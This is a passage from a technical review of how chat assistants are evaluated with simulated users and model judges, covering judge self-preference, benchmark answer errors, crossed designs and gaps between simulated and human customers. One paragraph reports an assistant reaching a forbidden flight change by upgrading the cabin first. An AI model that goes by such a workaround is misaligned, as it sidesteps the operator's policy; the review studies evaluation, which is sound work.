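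*GAUGE* also compares several results with a fixed limit of 20% failures, which makes satisfaction look more misleading than it was. In one test on retail tasks, GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. With both models, the conversations that the shopper rubric accepted failed less often than average. With GPT-5.4, 69.8% of the accepted conversations failed, compared with 79% of all conversations (an average reward of 0.21). With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52.9% and 68%.

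The evidence from real users has the same problem. In *SimulatorArena*, students rated 31 maths conversations 8 or more out of 10, and 12 of those were incorrect. This shows that students can be happy with a wrong answer, but without the failure rate for all 50 graded conversations, we cannot tell whether their ratings are uninformative.

### Good rankings and close decisions

Opus 4.8's scores on the supervisor rubric ranked the 25 configurations much as the verifiable reward did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A company choosing between two good assistants could still easily have picked the worse one:

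| Assistant | Tasks completed | Rank by tasks completed | Rank by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral Small | 28% | 25 | 23 |

The 25 configurations form 300 pairs, two of which have equal rewards. In 211 pairs, the success rates differ by at least 10 percentage points, and the judge preferred the less successful assistant in 0.9% of these. In the other 87 pairs, it did so in 31%. The overall correlation is high because most pairs are easy to rank, and because swapping a few configurations with adjacent ranks barely changes Spearman's ρ. Among the 11 most successful configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.51 depending on the judge, and was never statistically significant.

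Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to noise in the benchmark's reward. Among the stronger assistants, each success rate has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so a second run of the benchmark could also reverse some close pairs. Bodhwani and colleagues argue that this noise can't explain the result, because different judges often reversed different pairs. Running the benchmark twice and counting how many pairs the reward ranks differently would be a more direct check.

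A ranking is valid if it places better assistants above worse ones. A valid measure of success would also let a tester tell how often an assistant succeeds, or whether it succeeded in a particular conversation.

The shopper rubric had an AUC of 0.49 for single conversations, but it ordered about 84% of pairs of configurations correctly. Its scores were a poor guide to how often an assistant succeeded. Qwen3-32B at the higher temperature averaged 5.60 out of 7 and GPT-5.4 averaged 5.56, but Qwen completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 77%. A rule such as "release anything that scores above 5.5" would have approved both.

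### Who the judge and the user are

Absolute scores also depend on which company made the judge. On the seven-point scale, Opus 4.8 scored assistants higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude assistants than for others. The corresponding figure for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 was 0.67. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as self-preference by the Claude judges, although GPT judges that underrate Claude would produce the same pattern. Either way, a 0.75-point difference could decide whether an assistant passes a fixed threshold. It affected the ranking less, and Opus 4.8 still ranked three GPT configurations highest.

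The simulated user's personality also affected task success and satisfaction. In retail tasks, the researchers gave the user six personas, such as a cooperative customer, a rude one and a sceptical negotiator, without changing the facts of the task. The average reward fell from 0.47 with the benchmark's default user to 0.27 with the personas. Satisfaction on the shopper rubric ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 out of 7 across the personas. Assistants were equally successful with the anxious customer and the negotiator, but the satisfaction ratings for these two differed by 1.2 points. Changing the mix of personas could therefore raise or lower an assistant's satisfaction score without changing how many tasks it completes.

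Adjusting the scores for persona didn't solve the problem. Bodhwani and colleagues used the human ratings to reweight the personas, which raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reward from 0.71 to 0.80. When they tested the correction on a persona they had left out, the correlation was only 0.68. Averaging the four judges' scores didn't help with close pairs either, and still misranked 27 of 87. The error rate fell to 14.8% only when pairs whose scores were too similar were left unranked, and fewer than half of the close pairs were then ranked.

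Checking whether the conversation ended normally is free, and it caught the deliberately broken assistants about as well as the judge did. But only 3.5% of the failures among the 25 configurations were conversations that broke off. In the rest, the assistant finished normally but got something wrong. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend using the free check for every change to an assistant and the judge for larger differences. They also recommend repeating the comparison with a verifiable reward whenever the judge, the simulated user or the range of assistants changes.

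### When the database check is wrong

All of these results depend on the database check being correct, and it often isn't. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found so many wrong reference answers in the original τ-bench that even a perfect assistant could score only about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one airline task, the expected solution was to send the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an assistant that followed the policy failed.

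Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the customers' instructions. On the airline tasks, this changed which model came first:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

The faults carried over into τ²-bench, and its makers adopted many outside corrections only in March 2026. *GAUGE* describes some technical changes to the benchmark but mentions no corrected tasks, so it may have used the faulty ones. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for AI agents, leaves out nearly half of the 50 original airline tasks because of such faults.

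In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 τ²-bench verdicts from an audit of the retail tasks. The experts disagreed with 11 verdicts, of which eight were false failures and three were false passes. In one of the false failures, a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what their other flights would cost. The assistant correctly answered 708 dollars, but the program checked for 1,628, which included flights the customer no longer wanted. In one of the false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the assistant only transferred the customer to a human. It passed because the expected database was unchanged.

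Replacing the program with a judge wouldn't necessarily reduce errors. In the same audit, 9.8% of the τ²-bench verdicts were wrong, compared with 13.5% and 30.5% for two benchmarks that use LLM judges.

Random errors of this size are unlikely to explain why satisfaction didn't track success in *GAUGE*, where the panel's correlation between the two was slightly negative. When successes and failures are about equally common, randomly reversing a share $e$ of the verdicts multiplies a correlation by $1-2e$. If the true correlation were 0.5, reversing 10% of the verdicts would reduce it to 0.4, and reversing 30% would reduce it to 0.2.

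Errors that systematically penalise pleasing the customer are harder to rule out. The Decoder describes a τ²-bench case in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The expected response was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the cabin, which the policy did allow, and then changing the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure. The customer would have been satisfied, but whether the solution was acceptable for the airline depends on whether it meant to leave that option open. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out indirect changes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*.

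### Satisfaction as a separate quality

Even an accurate database check can't show whether an assistant was rude, slow or confusing. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to read pairs of τ-bench conversations and choose the more satisfying one. Each assistant had an average score covering task completion and conduct, including how efficiently it used its tools and whether it followed the policy. When two assistants had the same completion rate, people preferred the one with the better average. When the averages were the same, they preferred the one that completed more tasks.

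The second result seems to conflict with *GAUGE*, but the two studies gave different instructions. Kim and colleagues asked only which conversation was more satisfying, whereas *GAUGE* told its panel to separate the feeling of being served from whether the assistant solved the problem. That instruction may explain some of the missing correlation between satisfaction and task success.

People's ratings also depend on what they believe the assistant has done. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), goal completion correlated at 0.86 with the overall rating of a conversation. The same annotators judged both, so the figure shows that people like conversations they think succeeded. They can be wrong about that success, as the T-shirt customer would have been until the wrong shirt arrived.

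An assistant can also complete a task and still leave the user dissatisfied. In *PersonaCUABench*, a simulated user with a persona rephrased each task, sometimes adding conditions. When the assistant completed the original task in full, these users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% when the assistant had received the original instruction. Of the runs that lost completion points, 11.2% lost them because the assistant stopped where the user asked it to. A language model gave these ratings, so they show that completion and satisfaction scores can measure different things, but not how often real users would be dissatisfied.

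Real users' preferences can also differ from benchmark results. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) reports ratings collected on a platform where about 15,000 people used a coding assistant for their own work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of seven kinds of task. Only about 5% of sessions had a rating, and the users who gave ratings had sent more messages than others, so the ratings may not represent all users.

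The more of the outcome a user sees, the better their satisfaction can replace a check of that outcome. Someone who asked for an essay can read all of it, and if they know what they want, their opinion is close to what the tester wants to measure. But a customer who asks the assistant to change an order sees only the assistant's report. For tasks that change a website, *PersonaCUABench* therefore asks for one rating when the assistant finishes and another after the simulated user has seen what actually changed.

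## When one model plays the user and grades the answer

Suppose one model plays a user who wants a personal essay and then gives the finished essay 9 out of 10. If the assistant runs on the same model, the score may be high because the essay is good or because the model rates writing like its own more highly. A tester can give the user and the judge separate prompts, or use a different model for each. Separate prompts are easier to set up, but most of the possible distortions remain.

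### Four ways a shared model can distort the score

In the table, the grader is whatever produces the score, either the simulated user itself or a separate judge.

| Distortion | Example | With separate prompts to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The grader overrates essays that its own model wrote | Remains |
| Shared blind spots | The user doesn't notice that the draft has 680 words instead of 600, and neither does the grader | Remain |
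| Steering | The user asks for the kind of opening the grader likes, though the scenario doesn't mention openings | Weaker if the user can't see the rubric, but both roles still have the same tastes |
| Reading preferences into the answer | The grader knows the user wants dry humour and finds some in a flat draft | Avoidable if the tester leaves the preferences out of the grader's prompt, but the grader then can't check them |

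Only self-preference requires the assistant to use the same model as the grader or one from the same family. The other three can distort the scores of any company's assistant.

### How much judges favour their own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply be right. To separate bias from quality, a tester can keep the answer the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

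$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, $D$ is 3. The average $D$ was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

The same eight models also played doctors in 200 consultations. A Mistral model, which was neither a doctor nor a judge, played the patient. When the judges ranked these conversations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. The score bias in the last column is the difference between the model's own score and the other judges' average, on a scale from 0 to 5:

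| Judge | Rank bias, single answers | Rank bias, conversations of eight messages | Score bias, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
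| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Some self-preference remained when a model from another family played the patient. The figures were smaller for conversations, but the medical cases were different too, so this doesn't show that conversation weakens self-preference. The study didn't test what happens when the judge's own model plays the patient.

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but ranked them much higher than those judges did. A judge that scores every model strictly can produce this pattern, so comparing raw scores can hide self-preference.

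Hiding the authors' names did little to prevent the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the rubric didn't help either, which suggests that the judges respond to something in the answers, such as style or choice of evidence.

On average, the eight judges put their own answers in place 3.4. If they were all right, the average would be 4.5, the midpoint of places one to eight, so at least one judge ranked its own answers too high. No doctors checked the rankings, so any individual judge could still be right about its own answers.

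### Preference or uncertainty

Some of what earlier studies measured as self-preference is probably poor judgement on hard questions. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count only the difference between the judge's choices in the two cases as self-preference.

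On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of beating a correct one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and that about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The judges in that experiment were mostly small or old, and stronger ones may have a larger genuine self-preference. On one set of general requests, the corrected effect was around zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. It rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

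Uncertainty could also explain part of the medical results. An unsure judge tends to rank every answer nearer the middle, which would lift the Qwen models' answers from near the bottom. But uncertainty can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because the other judges already ranked Sol's answers near the middle, at about 4.7, while Sol ranked them near the top, at about 1.7.

Judges can still favor their own output when asked narrow questions with checkable answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B.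 GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, so its ratio compares two kinds of mistake that were mostly rare.

On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, after a correction for its general strictness. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, underrated GPT-5 by about 2 points. A judge therefore doesn't necessarily favour every model in its family, although Bodhwani and colleagues found a 0.75-point bias towards the same family on their seven-point scale. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference for the medical scores, so they were comparing each judge with other models, not with doctors.

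On a test of simple instructions, such as writing without commas, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judging several dimensions separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Its measure of bias also covers judges that systematically mark down their own work.

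### Mistakes that the user and the grader share

GPT-5's high ratio on code may come from repeated errors rather than taste, since a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program may misunderstand it again when it checks the program. In a simulated conversation, a model that plays both the user and the grader can miss the same fault twice. As the user, it doesn't complain, so the assistant has no reason to fix the fault, and as the grader, it doesn't mark the answer down.

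Evidence on how often models make the same mistakes comes from panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, reports that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

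$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, two judges from the same family count as $2/1.53 = 1.31$ votes, and two from different families count as $2/1.34 = 1.49$. The second judge therefore adds about a third of a vote if it comes from the same family and about half a vote if it comes from a different one. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family, which is a reason to doubt that two prompts to one model provide much of a check.

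Simulating a user and grading an answer are different tasks, so the model's errors in the two roles may be less correlated than the errors of two judges. When a program can check a requirement, such as the 600-word limit, using it avoids the shared mistake.

### What the simulated user changes on its own

Replacing only the simulated user can change scores substantially. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four assistants on τ²-bench with three models as the customer and kept everything else the same. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. All four assistants did best with Sonnet 5 in every domain. None of them was a Claude model, so self-preference does not explain this result. The rankings changed less than the scores, and in telecom they did not change at all.

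The simulated user's manner can also affect the results. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turned 75 programming tasks into conversations with a user who reveals the requirements gradually and inspects the code. Correctness still depended on the original tests and rubrics. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral user and 22.7% with one who behaved like a demanding senior developer, while Kimi K2.6 solved 13.3% and 14.7%. About 12% of the diagnosed causes of failure were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned.

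Neither of these experiments varied the grader along with the user, so they don't show that a user steers assistants towards what its own model rewards as a grader. *HAS-Bench* (2026) also kept the judge fixed, but it offers some reassurance on a related point. It compared assistants working alone with assistants that could consult a simulated person. GPT-4.1 benefited from the help whichever model played that person, so the benefit didn't depend on GPT-4.1 playing both roles.

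### A grader that knows what the user wanted

A grader needs to know the hidden preferences to check whether the assistant met them, but knowing them can make it lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the assistants' plans, and then their code, against a list of each task's goals. Some plans covered more than 80% of the goals, although the assistants had seen only a vague request. Almost every assistant then scored lower on its first version of the code than on its plan. The researchers attribute this partly to real omissions and partly to the grader being more lenient with plans, which are vague enough for a grader that knows the goals to find them there.

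By the end, Sonnet 4.6 had scored GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and itself as addressing over 90% of the goals on average, but the three assistants solved only 19% to 27% of the tasks. Bugs explain much of this gap, since code can address a goal and still fail a test. Even so, a tester who relied on the goal scores would have greatly overestimated the quality of the work.

### Swapping both roles in Claw-Eval

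*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 38 tasks in which an assistant advises a simulated user on a professional question. In one, a borrower asks about paying off part of a 30-year mortgage early. The assistant has to find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and the number of instalments already paid. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user and judges the assistant's questions and advice. An assistant passes a task if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 in each of three runs.

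To find out whether this arrangement favours Claude, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro take over both roles, and then GPT-5.4. They repeated all the conversations with three assistants. The table shows the share of tasks passed, with the number of tasks in brackets:

| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT-5.4 as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% (26) | 63.2% (24) | 50.0% (19) |
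| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% (25) | 57.9% (22) | 34.2% (13) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5% (23) | 55.3% (21) | 47.4% (18) |

Ye and colleagues find no bias toward Claude, because Claude came first whichever model played the user and graded the answers, and its lead was no larger when Claude filled those roles. But each task is worth 2.6 points, so Claude led the runner-up by one task in two of the setups and by two tasks in the third. These leads differ by only one task, which is too little to rule out a bias. The runner-up also changed between setups. Against GPT-5.4 alone, Claude led by three tasks when Claude or Gemini filled the roles and by only one when GPT-5.4 did.

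The order of the other two assistants changed with the model that played the user and graded the answers. GPT-5.4 trailed Gemini by 5.3 points when Claude did both jobs and by 2.6 when Gemini did, but led by 13.2 when GPT-5.4 did. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4's score fell less than its competitors' when GPT-5.4 took over both jobs. However, the 13.2-point lead amounts to only five tasks. If two equally good assistants differed on just five tasks, one of them would win all five about 6% of the time.

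If the effect is real, either role could cause it. GPT-5.4 may give higher grades to advice in its own style, or, when playing the user, it may give more helpful replies to the kinds of questions GPT-5.4 tends to generate as an assistant. It may also put Gemini at an unusual disadvantage, since Gemini passed nine fewer tasks when GPT-5.4 filled both roles than when Gemini did, while Claude passed five fewer and GPT-5.4 three fewer.

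Ye and colleagues replaced the model in both roles because a new judge reading the old transcripts would still be reading messages written by the old simulated user. This is a good reason to run new conversations, but rescoring the old ones with the new judge would have shown how much of the effect came from the judge.

### Crossing each user with each judge

In a fully crossed design, each assistant talks to each simulated user, and every judge scores every transcript. Here is an invented example with two model families, A and B. Each family supplies an assistant, a user and a judge, and the scores are out of 100:

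| User | Judge | Assistant A | Assistant B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| A | B | 73 | 71 | 2 |
| B | A | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| B | B | 70 | 72 | −2 |

The judge's effect is the change in A's lead when only the judge changes:

$$D_{\text{judge}} = (\text{A's lead with judge A}) - (\text{A's lead with judge B})$$

This is called a difference-in-differences. It is $12 - 2 = 10$ points with user A and $6 - (-2) = 8$ with user B, so the average is 9. A judge that is equally strict with both assistants doesn't affect the result, and neither does a real difference in quality, because it appears in both leads and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

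The same calculation for the user gives $12 - 6 = 6$ points with judge A and $2 - (-2) = 4$ with judge B, an average of 5. A tester who swapped both roles at once, as in *Claw-Eval*, would see A's lead fall by 14 points but wouldn't know that 9 came from the judge and 5 from the user.

The judge's effect is also 2 points larger with user A than with user B. Steering would produce such a difference, because user A's messages would lead to conversations in which judge A favors assistant A more.

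A difference-in-differences can't show which judge is biased, but a judge from a third model family can help. If the third judge's scores put A's lead with user A at 5 points, judge A would be adding 7 points relative to that judge and judge B would be subtracting 3. These comparisons can't reveal blind spots that all the models share, so finding those requires people or a program.

*Claw-Eval* already has most of what a crossed design needs. Its three assistants, three simulated users, 38 tasks and three runs make 1,026 conversations. If Ye and colleagues kept the transcripts, the two missing judges could score them without any new conversations.

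The harder problem is the small number of tasks. When about half the tasks succeed, a pass rate from 38 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. A difference-in-differences combines four such rates, which doubles the standard error to about 16 points if the results are independent. GPT-5.4's position relative to Gemini shifted by 15.8 points between the Gemini and GPT-5.4 columns, or about one standard error. Using the same tasks throughout reduces the error somewhat. If the results were fully independent, reducing the error to 4 points would take about 600 tasks.

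Published checks usually change the model in one role at a time. For example, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) replaced a Gemini judge with GPT-5.6 in one experiment and Gemini-based simulated users with Qwen3-based ones in others. Such checks can reveal a problem with either role, but not one that arises only when a particular simulated user is paired with a particular judge.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a small crossed comparison of simulated users. The researchers trained one assistant with gpt-oss-20b as the user and another with gpt-oss-120b, then tested both assistants with both users. Partway through training, each assistant did better with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, which gives a difference-in-differences of 12.7 points. The researchers trained each assistant only once and don't consider the advantage stable, but the result suggests that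 an assistant can adapt to one simulated user's habits.

### One model in two roles in *Enjoy Your Talk*

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, require the assistant, the simulated user and the judge to come from different model families. In their main experiment, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the user, the judge and one of the 17 assistants. They acknowledge that the user and the judge share a model, but point out that the user's prompt contains a persona and a goal while the judge's contains the rubric. Using different prompts leaves self-preference and shared blind spots in place, as the table of distortions indicates.

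To estimate the effect, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro rescore 46 conversations. The table shows how this changed the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of the eleven combinations of assistant and persona collection:

| Assistant | Empathy | Fit with the persona | Human-like conversation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −61.0 | −24.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −17.0 | −3.2 | −13.0 | 0.0 |
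| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14.8 | −35.2 | −10.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +9.8 | −7.4 | +1.6 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +31.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all eleven | −11.2 | −13.2 | −12.0 | −1.8 |

Gong and colleagues interpret the change as a general offset that leaves the rankings intact, but the figures don't support this well. Empathy scores fell by 61 points for one assistant and rose by 31 for another, whereas the original averages of all 17 assistants lay between about 56 and 77. Shifts like these would reorder the assistants if they held across all the conversations. But each combination had only about four conversations, so the shifts may be largely noise.

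When DeepSeek replaced Gemini as judge, the Gemini assistants' scores fell less than average or rose on all three qualities. They should have fallen the most if Gemini had favoured its own family, so there is no sign that it did. DeepSeek isn't a neutral judge either, since two of its own models were among the assistants.

Satisfaction scores look much more stable, and the researchers recommend them for comparisons between papers. But most assistants scored close to the maximum, so two judges could agree just by giving nearly every assistant a high score.

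As the user, Gemini also labelled its own intentions and emotions at each turn, and the assistants had to guess the labels. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the user's underlying intent more accurately than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though a Gemini assistant might be expected to guess Gemini's labels best. DeepSeek was correct 57.6% and 79.9% of the time in the two persona collections, compared with 46.1% and 47.3% for Gemini.

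The researchers also compared the judge with five human annotators, who rated 59 turns. The judge's empathy scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.87, but the annotators could see the judge's scores while they worked, which probably raised the agreement. The judge's scores were most generous for Claude Sonnet 4.6, again a model from another family.

Since Gemini played the user in all the rescored conversations, the test can't show whether its messages favoured particular assistants.

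### The case for combining the roles

A person who wanted a dry essay and got a sentimental one knows how disappointed they are, while anyone else reading the conversation can only estimate it. The user is therefore the obvious one to ask about how the conversation felt.

The argument is weaker for a simulated user, because its rating is also an estimate of how the person it simulates would feel. But the simulated user can use information that isn't in the transcript, such as the private assessments that Naous and colleagues trained simulated users to write before each message. A tester could pass these assessments to a separate judge, but this would take another model call.

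Combining the roles also requires fewer model calls. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants handle emotional situations, such as comforting a distressed user or regaining trust after a mistake. After each reply, one model writes the user's next message, updates two scores and decides whether to stop. The scores, both from 0 to 100, measure the user's negative emotion and the user's relationship with the assistant. A separate judge that scored every turn would roughly double the number of evaluation calls.

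The final numbers determine the score. Each scenario defines a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. For a value $x$ that has moved towards the good outcome, the score is

$$f(x) = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

with a maximum of 1. Movement towards failure counts as negative, down to −1. Suppose a user starts with a negative emotion of 80 and the target is 30. If the conversation brings it down to 50, the score is $(50-80)/(30-80) = 0.6$. If the relationship rises from 10 to 30 and its target is 50, that score is 0.5. With equal weights, the assistant gets 0.55.

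Zhu and colleagues also use the changes after each reply to train assistants. If the model's estimates are right, these changes show which reply upset the user, which a final score can't do.

The drawback is that the tester can't replace the grader without replacing the user. A model that is too easily comforted writes friendlier messages, records a better mood and may end the conversation early. Zhu and colleagues therefore ranked the assistants with two different simulated users and compared the rankings with people's choices between assistants.

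A tester can keep the simulated user's rating and add separate checks for anything that doesn't depend on how the user feels. For the essay, the simulated user could rate how much it liked the result, while a program counts the words and a judge from another model family checks whether the essay ends with a lesson.

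## How closely simulated users resemble people

A separate judge doesn't help much if the simulated user sends messages that a person would never send. In PRISM-X, simulated users sounded much less natural than real ones, but the study didn't measure how this difference affects an assistant's success at a task. Two studies from 2026 measured this by running τ-bench with people as users and again with models as users.

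### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench tasks. Participants read the instruction that a simulated customer would normally get, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Participants then said whether the assistant had completed the task and rated qualities such as its efficiency. The researchers also had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks with the same assistant.

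They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these compare behaviour: style, how much information users give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each behaviour score averages several measured habits. If a habit has the rate $M$ among a model's messages and $H$ among people's, its score is

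$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The score for this habit is $2 \times 1/(1+29) \times 100$, or about 7.

The fifth score compares how often the assistant succeeded. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the success rates with simulated users and with people:

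$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, and $N$ is the total number of tasks. An ECE of 0.1 gives a score of 90. The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of conversations match the participants' ratings.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
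| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 44.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 67.1 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 48.9 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 45.3 |
| Task success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 61.7 |

The figures for people measure how closely the groups of participants matched one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable GPT models generally scored higher, but this pattern did not hold in other model families. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

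People's score of 97.4 for ratings looks too high. It would mean that participants who had different conversations about the same task differed by less than 3% of the rating scale on average, although some scales had only three options. The score may come from comparing group averages, which would be an unfair standard for a model that has to match individual ratings. But even with a score of 75 for ratings, about the same as the models', people would have an index of 89.

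The index also compares overall rates, so a model could score well without reproducing the differences between one customer and another.

### Early disclosure, politeness and weak pushback

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for their name and ZIP code. A participant answered "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the assistant. GPT-4o needed three turns, while the participant needed eight.

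In another task, the assistant found the wrong flight reservation. The participant rejected the proposed changes with "No" and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o also played this customer. When the assistant pointed out that a reservation was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and told the assistant to add three bags to the reservation it had found.

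Zhou and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the differences, but the overall rates point the same way:

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change course, for example with "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A program counted these expressions in all messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. The last row therefore doesn't show how often users change course in response to an error.

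With customers who disclose this much early on, an assistant that never asks questions can do as well as one that does.

### Success rates and ratings

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks when people acted as the customer. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" that makes assistants look better than they are.

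Some models came much closer to the human result. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the ECE was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. The gap between the overall success rates can't exceed the ECE, so it was at most about 8 points. The benchmark was therefore about as hard with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with people, but the model's index was only 60.3, largely because its messages were so unlike people's.

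Models also rated the assistant more generously than the participants did. When GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations, its average score for how human the assistant seemed was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale, or 55% of the range. Its overall ratings were higher than the participants' by 18% of the range, but it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task. GPT-5.1 had only read these conversations, while the participants had used the assistant themselves.

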